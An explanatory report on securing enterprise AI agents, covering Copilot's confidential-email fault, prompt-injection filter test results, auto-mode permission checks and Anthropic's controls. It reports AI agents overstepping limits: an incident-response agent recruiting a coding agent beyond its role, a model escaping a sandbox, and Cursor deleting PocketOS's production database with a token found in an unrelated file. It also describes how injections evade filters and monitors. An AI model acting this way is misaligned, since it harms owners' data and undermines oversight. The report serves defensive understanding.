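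Coverage also differs between applications. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, content excluded from Copilot in the Office applications may remain available in Teams and Copilot Chat. Microsoft has since closed some gaps. In mid-April, it began extending DLP rules to labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, including on an employee's laptop, as it announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026).

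Files without labels are harder to protect. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control for Cowork, an agent feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot that is separate from Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The control would exclude sensitive files and emails even without labels, provided Purview had already classified them. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

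### The confidential-email fault

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential, even though customers' DLP rules should have prevented it. The customers had applied the labels and written the rules correctly. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot use messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
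|---|---|
| January 21 | Customers first report the problem |
| February 3 | Microsoft issues a service advisory, identifies the code issue and begins to deploy a fix |
| February 10 | Microsoft says the fix is still rolling out |
| February 18 | Microsoft says it is contacting some of the affected users |
| February 20 | Microsoft says the fix has reached most affected environments |

The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft dated the problem to January 21, but the site could not establish whether that was when the fault began or when customers first noticed it. Microsoft found the cause less than three hours after logging the problem on February 3, at least 13 days after the first reports. According to TechInformed, the public notices did not disclose when the defect entered the software, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

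The advisory also made the fault easy to miss. It described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds like a problem with the quality of the summaries. An administrator who read only the advisory's first sentence might not have realised that a security control had failed. The Stack notes that the advisory went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later.

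Microsoft said in its defence that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. Copilot drew on emails users had written and stored in their own folders, and ordinary access rights still applied. The fault did not let an employee search the chief executive's drafts, so it was much less serious than a breach that exposed mail to strangers.

But companies write these DLP rules to restrict what Copilot processes, even when the user is allowed to read the original. Suppose a lawyer drafts a confidential email about a takeover and later asks Copilot to summarize the week's work. Copilot could include the takeover, and the lawyer might paste the summary into a report for a wider group without noticing. Microsoft's statement that its "data protection policies remained intact" is therefore hard to accept in full. The rules still existed, but Copilot did not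 follow them for these two folders. Microsoft did acknowledge that Copilot should have excluded the emails.

### Testing whether a control works

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which the author sent an email labelled confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. The rule worked only because Microsoft's fix had already arrived. The fault had affected the author's environment, but the author, a specialist in Microsoft 365, had not noticed until a reader mentioned it.

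In *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, Redmond (2026) tested new rules meant to stop Copilot from using external email and to stop users from sharing files with certain people. Purview showed that it had finished distributing the rules, but they did not block anything for days. A company that relied on the status page instead of testing the rules would have believed it was protected during that time.

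Bertram recommends asking Copilot the same question before and after switching on the rule. If Copilot finds the test file the first time, a refusal afterwards is good evidence that the rule caused it, rather than a failure to find the file. The refusal should also be recognisable. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) shows a notice telling the user that Copilot left out some relevant content because of the organisation's policy.

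A test with messages only in the inbox would have passed throughout the fault, which affected Sent Items and Drafts. A company should put labelled messages in several folders and test each application in which its employees use Copilot. It should also keep an unlabelled message that Copilot ought to find, to show that the search still works. Repeating the test every morning could have revealed this fault within a day of its reaching the company's environment, though the test would still miss faults in places it did not cover.

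A customer that finds a failure cannot repair Microsoft's code, but it can report the problem and suspend Copilot for the people who handle the most sensitive email. It can also test the check on tool calls by having an agent attempt a harmless action that a rule should block and confirming that an alert reaches the security team. In a test environment, it can disconnect the security service to see whether the agent stops or continues.

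## EchoLeak and how well prompt-injection filters perform

In 2025, security researchers found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Unlike the confidential-email fault, which involved no attacker, EchoLeak could have let an outsider steal company data. An email to an employee could make Copilot disclose the data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions did not recognise the email as an attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no affected customers.

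Training employees to avoid suspicious links would not have stopped the attack. Ordinary permissions would not have stopped it either, because Copilot needs access to its user's email and files to work. Every customer relied on the same filter, so an email that got past it at one company would probably have got past it at others. Customers could have reduced the damage by limiting what Copilot could read, but only Microsoft could fix the flaw. EchoLeak has no known victims, so there is no dwell time to measure. A company might have struggled to notice an attack, because Copilot normally uses emails to answer questions.

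### How a filter decides

A guardrail classifier is a model that estimates how likely text is to be an attack. Its developers train it on examples of attacks and of harmless text, and it learns which features distinguish them. The classifier scores each new email, for example 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold the vendor or customer has chosen, the filter blocks the email.

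Other filters use a general language model to judge each message. Uber does this for its customer-facing agents. As Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues explain in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), the model receives a list of requests the agent should handle, followed by the customer's message, and outputs a single token for "allow" or "block". The list for a ride-booking assistant might cover questions about fares but not requests for medical advice.

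A filter's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Both are needed to judge a filter, because one that blocked every email would have a perfect detection rate but be unusable.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Pal and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they changed their lists. With a list of permitted requests, Uber's filter let through 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked and blocked 3.6% of legitimate ones. When they added a list of forbidden requests, it let through 2.0% but blocked 8.2% of legitimate messages. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared several commercial filters, including Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrails, and also concluded that stronger security often makes a system less usable. They work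 for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters they compared.

False alarms are a particular problem for agents that read technical material. The defences in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) flagged 5.7% of harmless retrievals. Most of the flagged retrievals contained text that resembled instructions, such as documentation describing system commands.

If an agent has no access to the payroll folder, a permission check refuses every request for it, however an attacker words an email. A filter might miss the email. Its published detection rate measures its performance on one set of past attacks, and an attacker can try to evade the filter by rewording the message. Companies also use filters because many harmful requests fall within an agent's permissions, so a permission check would allow them.

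### The cloud platforms' filters

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested filters from all three large cloud providers on agents that read cloud logs to diagnose technical faults. Shah works at Amazon but ran the test independently. The test set contained 32 attacks placed among realistic log entries and error reports, plus ten harmless records for comparison.

Azure Prompt Shields, Microsoft's filter for prompt injection, flagged one of the 32 attacks. Google's Model Armor flagged none. Bedrock Guardrails did not inspect the results that tools returned to the agent, so it could not detect the attacks. The filters did flag the same instructions when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log text. According to Shah, classifiers learn to recognise blunt commands, but the log entries made these instructions look like routine maintenance.

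Shah wrote all the attacks, and they do not represent the mix a company would receive. Still, a filter that misses all 32 probably catches fewer than one in ten attacks of this kind. Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that its reward programme does not cover ways around its guardrails.

The choice of model made a large difference. Llama 3.3 70B issued the attacker's exact command in 86% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did in 160 trials. Shah's software intercepted the commands, so none of them ran. When Shah told the agents to investigate without fixing anything, most models stopped following the attacks almost entirely, but Llama still followed them in 30% of trials.

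### Much better results on known attacks

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reports very different results. The three researchers, none of whom works for a filter vendor, compared 33 filters and general-purpose models. On two public collections of injection prompts, the commercial filter Lakera Guard detected 95.6% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 14.4%. PIGuard, another dedicated detector, detected 92.1%, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.3%. No general-purpose model detected more than 69.2%, although the researchers had asked those models to look for harmful content, not specifically for injection.

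Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 emails a month, of which 100 contain an injection. If the filters performed as they did in this test, Lakera Guard would catch about 96 attacks and PIGuard about 92. But Lakera Guard would also flag roughly 14,400 harmless emails, compared with about 300 for PIGuard. About one in 150 of Lakera Guard's alerts would be a real attack, compared with almost one in four of PIGuard's. A security team could investigate PIGuard's roughly 400 alerts a month, but it would probably start ignoring Lakera Guard's 14,500.

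Both filters might do worse with an agent. The test did not involve agents, and both collections have been public since 2024 or earlier, so developers may have trained their filters on similar attacks. Shah's attacks were new and resembled ordinary work, which probably explains much of the difference in detection rates. Shah did not test Lakera Guard or PIGuard, so their performance on those logs is unknown.

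### Defences that monitor an agent's actions

Some newer defences examine what an agent is about to do as well as what it reads. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) tracks where each value in a tool call came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and the account number comes from an email. Agent-Sentry first compares the payment with patterns from earlier legitimate runs. If the result is unclear, it checks whether the account number is a known value from a trusted source. If that is also inconclusive, it uses a language model to judge whether the payment fits the user's request.

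*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence built at Oracle that can block an action, ask the user to confirm it, or give the agent feedback so that it can correct itself. Across six benchmarks, the defence reduced successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the model. These are relative reductions, so if 40 of every 100 attacks succeeded without the defence, about five to eleven would still succeed with it.

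*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose a confidential document. DreamGuard blocks an action if its immediate risk passes one threshold, and holds it if the combined risk, including evidence from earlier steps, passes another. On benchmarks, it intervened before the first dangerous action in 96.3% of unsafe multi-step sequences. In an online test with running agents, its safety rate was 72.9%, and it preserved 90.4% of task utility. The two safety figures measure different things, but the lower one is probably a better guide to what a company should expect.

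The table compares the tests that report both detection and false alarms.

| Defence | Test set | Attacks detected or blocked | False alarms | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | 32 attacks and 10 harmless records in cloud logs | 1 of 32 | None reported | Shah, independently |
| Model Armor | Same logs | 0 of 32 | None reported | Shah |
| Lakera Guard | Two public collections of injection prompts | 95.6% | 14.4% | Waibl and colleagues, independently |
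| PIGuard | Same collections | 92.1% | 0.3% | Waibl and colleagues |
| Persona Guardrail | About 2,000 messages to and from four types of agent | 95.3% | 3.6% | Uber, its developer |
| Agent-Sentry | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two sets of simulated agent tasks | 94.3% of injections that would have succeeded | About 5% of harmless runs | Its developers |

Uber also reports that in production, its filter wrongly allows fewer than 2% of interactions and wrongly blocks fewer than 1%. But Uber designed and tested the filter against customers who deliberately misuse an agent, and it does not inspect the agent's intermediate steps. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how well it would stop attacks like EchoLeak, in which the user is innocent and the malicious instructions arrive in outside content.

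### How often attacks succeed against the models

A model may still ignore an injection that a filter misses. AI developers publish attack success rates in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. VentureBeat reports these rates for Claude Opus 4.6. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, and the digital agency Digital Applied (2026) gives those for Claude Fable 5.

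| Model and card date | Task | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 0.43% |
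| Claude Mythos Preview | ART, a benchmark of injection attacks | 1 | 0.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART | 100 | 4.8% |
| Most vulnerable Gemini model in the April comparison | ART | 100 | 75.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, against attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

Models have become much harder to hijack. On screen-based tasks, the success rate of a single attempt fell about fortyfold between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The improvement has not been uniform. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside injection benchmark from Gray Swan, but that its coding and computer-use scores were between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

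In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a newer model, cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not prove the model reliable in every setting. The same caution applies to injection tests.

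Results from different tests are not directly comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the attacker's command in Shah's 160 trials, yet a single attack succeeded 12% of the time when Anthropic tested the same model on screen-based tasks. Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% on coding in February, while the later Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09% in the coding test that Digital Applied cites, most likely because the later test used harder attacks, not because the newer model was worse. Developers also count success differently. One may report the share of all attempts that worked, and another the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

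A company choosing a model should therefore look for results that match the kind of task its agent will do, the safeguards it will use, and the model version. Anthropic published the Fable 5 card in June and had introduced Fable 5.2 by November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What happens after 100 attempts

A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.99, so the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success. In general, for a success rate *p* and *n* attempts:

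chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance after 100 attempts is still about 10%.

Real attempts are not independent. If they were, the 17.8% single-attempt success rate for Opus 4.6 would give an attacker an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and near certainty in 200. The measured rate after 200 was 78.6%. For Mythos Preview on ART, the rate after 100 attempts would be 45% if attempts were independent, but the measured rate was 4.8%.

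The likely reason is that some attacks work nearly every time and others almost never do. In Shah's test, GPT-4o resisted one attack in all five trials and followed another in all five. When results are this consistent, repeating a failed attack achieves little, so the formula overstates the danger from an attacker who keeps sending the same email.

The formula can also understate the danger, because a capable attacker learns from each failure and changes the next attempt. It doesn't include the defender's response either. A company that notices the first 20 failures can block the sender before the 21st attempt. But an attacker with access to the same commercial filter could test emails privately and send only one that passes, so the company would see no failed attempts.

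### Whether filters are worth using

Filters are fast and cheap. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, PIGuard took about a fifth of a second per prompt and cost about two cents per thousand prompts. Filters also stop many common attacks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that filters could often block existing jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model into breaking its rules, especially jailbreaks not designed to evade filters. Jailbreaks differ from injections, but the same pattern probably holds for injection attacks copied from existing ones.

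Determined attackers design their attacks to evade filters, and an attacker who wants one company's acquisition plans has good reason to make that effort. Shah cites research by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested.

Filters are still useful despite this objection. A filter that removes most copied attacks reduces the number that reach the model, and its alerts can show that someone is targeting the company. But a company should not give an agent access to sensitive data and the open internet on the assumption that a filter will catch every attack.

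A second layer of defence may help less than multiplying the failure rates suggests. Suppose a filter misses 8% of attacks and the model follows 1% of those that reach it. If these failures were independent, only eight attacks in 10,000 would succeed. But an instruction that gets past the filter because it looks routine may get past the model for the same reason. Shah found models that recognised obvious attacks but followed disguised ones.

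### Limiting the harm when a filter misses

An egress control does not have this weakness, because it checks where the data is going, not how the attack is worded. Suppose a recruitment agent reads a CV with a hidden instruction to send the other applicants' details to an outside website. If the filter misses the instruction and the model follows it, an agent that can reach any website sends the details out within seconds, but if the agent can reach only the company's recruitment system, the network blocks the connection.

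A blocked connection is also a much clearer warning of an attack than a filter score of 0.6, because a recruitment agent has no reason to contact an unfamiliar website. If the company reports blocked connections to its security team, the team could discover the attack within minutes and remove the CV before another agent reads it.

The agent must not be able to change the control. Clinton recommends sending all outgoing traffic through a proxy (an intermediate server) that the agent's environment cannot reconfigure or bypass, as Claude Cowork does in its remote sessions. The sandbox must also contain the agent. Anthropic reports that during external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, an incident the company rated low severity.

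If the recruitment agent can also send email, an attacker can still use that approved route. Clinton suggests letting an agent that reads untrusted content draft emails but not send them without human review. The reviewer might then notice an unfamiliar recipient or an unexpected list of names.

An egress control also doesn't prevent harm inside the company. The hidden instruction could tell the agent to rank the attacker's CV first or reject a stronger candidate, neither of which requires data to leave. Agent-Sentry has a similar gap because it checks only tool calls. Sequeira and colleagues note that an injection could still make an agent summarise an email incorrectly or put a phishing link in its answer.

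Customers cannot install their own proxy around a product like Copilot, because Microsoft runs the environment. They can ask Microsoft which outside destinations Copilot can reach, and keep their most sensitive files where Copilot cannot access them.

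## Anthropic's incident-response agent and Claude Cowork

Anthropic uses an agent to help its engineers respond when a production system fails. In November 2025 the agent did something nobody had planned, with no attacker involved and no change to its tools or permissions. Clinton described the episode in July 2026. The account comes entirely from Anthropic, which sells the model involved and had an interest in publishing a case that ended well.

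### Why Anthropic accepted the risk

During an incident, the on-call engineer has to open a Slack channel, bring in the right colleagues and search the logs, then write a report afterward. Anthropic gave an agent three tools for this work, which let it read production logs, run the response in Slack and draft the report in a Google document. The logs contained no personal data.

Clinton's team assessed the agent with the four questions it asks about any proposed agent. The agent could create documents and post messages, but it could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside services. The worst outcome the team could think of was the agent posting mildly sensitive log lines in an already restricted channel. A record of every action also went to Anthropic's security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from across the company so that its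 security team can search them and receive alerts. Clinton expected anything unusual to show up there within minutes.

The team also decided that the agent read no untrusted content, because the logs and Slack messages were internal and an attacker would have needed an insider or a compromised account to plant an instruction in them. This is the weakest part of the assessment, because logs often record text that outsiders supply, such as the address of a requested web page, and Shah's test showed that some models follow instructions hidden in logs. Anthropic may remove such text from its logs, but Clinton does not mention it.

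Anthropic does not limit all its agents this tightly. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to do a year earlier.

### What the model upgrade changed

In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause of the failure in an error record before any engineer arrived. In its written reasoning, it treated its assigned work as finished, then considered whether it could also fix the problem.

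The incident-response agent had no access to the code, so it asked for a fix from another Anthropic agent that had access and took requests over Slack. The second agent wrote the fix and submitted it as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review. A person checked the fix before releasing it.

Several limits remained in place. The incident-response agent never gained access to the code, the coding agent could only propose a change, and a person still had to approve it. Staff could read the exchange in the Slack channel. Clinton estimates that the worst possible result had grown only slightly, to a proposed code change that contained a line from the production logs. But that estimate depends on the reviewer, and a tired engineer could approve a faulty fix during an outage. This risk did not exist when the agent only posted messages and drafted reports.

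The original list of tools gave no warning of this behaviour because it described Slack as a way to send messages, and the effect of a message depends on who reads it. Once an agent that wrote code was also reading Slack, permission to post a message was in effect permission to request code. The older model had the same permission but had never used it this way. To anticipate the change, Anthropic would have had to list every agent the first one could contact and what each could do.

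Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions instead of relying on what the current model cannot do. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), also from Anthropic, supports this. It found that when something outside a deliberately weakened sandbox would help with the task, recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. A company should therefore reassess an agent after a model upgrade, just as it would after adding a tool.

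The episode is weaker evidence about detection, because Anthropic's staff reconstructed the agent's reasoning from logs afterwards and Clinton does not report how long it took anyone to notice. An automated alert might well have missed it, since a Slack message from an agent that regularly posts on Slack looks normal. Anthropic has since made requests between agents a regular part of its incident response, and staff monitor them.

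### Claude Cowork's controls

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, such as analysing files and preparing documents. Cowork acts for an employee, who remains accountable for the result, whereas the incident-response agent has its own account and a single job. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced in October that business customers would no longer choose between Cowork and ordinary chat. A conversation begins as a chat and moves to a cloud environment run by Anthropic when the task requires code or files.

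Suppose a financial analyst asks Cowork to compare last quarter's travel spending with the budget. The analyst first signs in through the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff accounts. The company can give different groups different capabilities, and when the analyst leaves, it can remove their access to Cowork in the same place as all their other access.

Cowork then needs a connector to the accounting system. An administrator must enable it for the organisation and can restrict it to certain roles. The analyst must also authorise the connection to their own account. Cowork cannot use a payroll connector that the administrator has not enabled, even if the analyst is allowed to open payroll records directly.

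Administrators can also remove individual actions from a connector, so the company could let Cowork search the accounts but not delete entries. Clinton argues that an agent will never attempt an action that isn't in its tool list. That may be true of a single connector, but the incident-response agent had no tool for writing code and got the code by asking another agent. Removing the delete action prevents deletions only if Cowork has no other way to delete the same records.

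When the analyst's task runs in the cloud, its temporary sandbox does not contain the token for the accounting system. Cowork sends its request to an intermediate server, which adds the token outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, an attacker who took over the sandbox would find only short-lived credentials for that session. The attacker could still misuse the access by making Cowork send requests to the accounting system, because the server would add the token as usual.

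An egress proxy also limits where the sandbox can send data. By default, Enterprise customers' sandboxes have no network access, but administrators can allow particular destinations. InfoQ (2026) reports that in a controlled exercise, a phishing message persuaded an employee to give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plausible request to collect cloud credentials and send them outside the company. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter looking for malicious instructions would have had little evidence of an attack, because the request came from the real user. A sandbox without the credentials would have left Claude Code with nothing to send, and a proxy could have blocked the destination.

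Cowork can stream a record of its activity to the company's SIEM, but only after an administrator chooses a destination. The record includes each tool call, its inputs, whether it succeeded and which user it was for. By default, it also includes the text of prompts, so the analyst's questions about a confidential budget would be copied into a system that the whole security team may be able to read.

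Finally, one setting disables connectors for every user, including those with active sessions. An administrator can also remove one group's access, or disable writing in one connector while everyone continues to read from it. These options could stop an attack quickly once someone has noticed it. Clinton describes the all-user setting as applying to connectors, so a company would need to check whether it also stops work on local files.

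Anthropic has added more controls since July. One feature lets a customer's security software inspect prompts and tool calls before Claude processes them, according to Constantin's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* (2026). In November, Anthropic also added a security centre, limits on which network addresses people can connect from, and remote sign-out, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Enterprise Security Controls* (2026). Another feature stops Claude from reading files and emails with certain Microsoft sensitivity labels, but Anthropic promises this only on a "best-effort basis" in *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available*.

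Clinton gives no test results for any of Cowork's controls. A company can check some of them itself, for example by asking Cowork to delete a dummy record or contact a website that is not on the list.

### Missing records and wider reach

In July 2026, Cowork activity did not appear in Anthropic's Compliance API or its formal audit logs. The Compliance API lets a company retrieve records of how its employees use Claude, for audits or legal requests. Clinton acknowledged the gap and directed customers to the telemetry stream. A company that had not set up the stream would have had little to examine after an incident.

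Anthropic has since closed part of this gap. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta that gives Enterprise customers session transcripts, including prompts, responses and tool calls, linked to a verified user. The beta does not cover Claude Code on the web or sessions run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud platforms. The announcement doesn't mention the formal audit logs, so customers who rely on them should check whether Cowork now appears there.

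Anthropic warns that it captures transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines only while the Compliance API is switched on. If a company introduced Cowork in May but did not switch on the API until September, it could not retrieve those transcripts for the months in between, and an intrusion that began in June might be impossible to reconstruct.

Clinton also warned that Claude Code and Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, can reach more than Cowork's connectors can. Even if an administrator removes the delete action from a database connector, an agent in an engineer's browser could open the database's management page and delete the database there. A coding agent could delete it from the command line.

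Agents' access to the local computer has changed less. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts shell commands, but Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the agent's file tools and MCP servers run outside it. In July, Cowork's desktop app also still had direct access to the user's files, browser and screen. The cloud sandbox does not contain those actions, so a company using Cowork needs separate limits on the computer itself.

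### How Claude Code checks its own actions

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an alternative called auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

The agent can read files and edit them within the project without this review. The second model compares most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, with what the user asked for. It does not see the agent's explanations or tool results, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action, and instructions hidden on a web page cannot reach it directly. However, it also lacks useful context. If a user asks Claude to cancel a job and Claude proposes cancelling a particular job number, the second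 model cannot tell whether Claude looked up that number or made it up.

The review has two stages. The first makes a quick decision and is supposed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage checks the action more carefully and can allow it. If the second stage also blocks it, Claude receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three such blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

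In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked it. The permission system would presumably have allowed the change, so auto mode had an advantage here over a check that looks only at permissions.

### Missed actions and false alarms

Like the prompt-injection filters, auto mode misses some dangerous actions and raises some false alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports new miss rates but no new false-alarm rate.

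| Anthropic's test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by its employees, March 2026 | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request, March | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside, March | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, August | Not stated | 7% missed, down from 12% before improvements |

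At the March rates, if a team's agents attempted 10,000 harmless actions and ten dangerous ones in a month, auto mode would block 40 of the harmless actions and allow about two of the dangerous ones. An agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false alarm, but a single dangerous action that gets through could delete a database.

The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to everyday work, because it comes from real mistakes by agents. But it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

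The second stage also causes some of the misses. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

People did much worse in Anthropic's comparison. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, and they did worse as sessions grew longer. However, they were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose mistake could take down their company's website.

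Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate was only 0.09% when the same models ran without the check, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported that an outside researcher had found a way past auto mode that the researcher said usually worked.

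### An independent test

An academic test produced much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Its permission check allowed 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the user's authority and blocked 19 of the 52 legitimate ones. When the researchers resubmitted the 24 actions, the check allowed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

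The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so these are not everyday error rates. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old files but doesn't mention that this covers only the user's own files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the check has no information about the unstated rule. Across the three coding agents in the study, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had retrieved.

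When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, Claude Code's check missed only two of the 24 actions, and its false-alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. In a fresh run of all 128 tasks with the rules included, Claude Code proposed no unauthorised actions. Real users would probably write less complete rules, since the researchers took theirs from the answer key. Even so, telling an agent whose files it may delete takes one sentence and appears to help both the agent and the check.

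Clear instructions do not always prevent harm. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested, but the user had authorised it without knowing that it would have a harmful side effect. One command overwrote source code and the other removed three database tables.

By November 12, auto mode was nevertheless the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic has begun extending it to its other apps, although the company's published error rates apply only to Claude Code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Administrators can turn auto mode off or add rules that forbid particular tools or commands. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, these rules apply in every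 mode, so a company does not have to rely on the second model to block a command it has forbidden.

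## A coding agent deletes the PocketOS production database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. No attacker was involved, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

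Most of the public evidence comes from the two companies. Founder Jer Crane published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. Railway replied within the week with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on what the agent did but differ on how much Railway's design was to blame.

### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

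The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. This required an access token for Railway, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, and Railway carried it out immediately. The volume held live production data that customers depended on. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and the volume's backups disappeared too.

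Crane discovered the deletion quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. When customers arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

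On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The harm was therefore several days of disruption and manual work rather than the permanent loss of three months of bookings.

### Five controls between the agent and the data

| Control | Did it exist? | Did it apply to this call? | Could it have refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | Yes | In spirit, though the rule that the agent later quoted concerned another kind of command | No |
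| Cursor's approvals and sandbox | Yes | Unknown, because Crane does not give the settings | Yes, with the default settings |
| Token's scope | Yes, by workspace, project and environment | No, the token covered the whole account | Yes, if the token had excluded production |
| Confirmation or delay at Railway | Only in the dashboard | No | A delay would have made the deletion reversible |
| Separate backups | Railway kept offsite copies | Only after the deletion | No, but a separate copy limits the loss |

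Crane says that both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules told the agent to avoid destructive actions. The rule the agent later quoted doesn't mention storage volumes. It forbids destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asks for them. A more explicit rule might have helped, but Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

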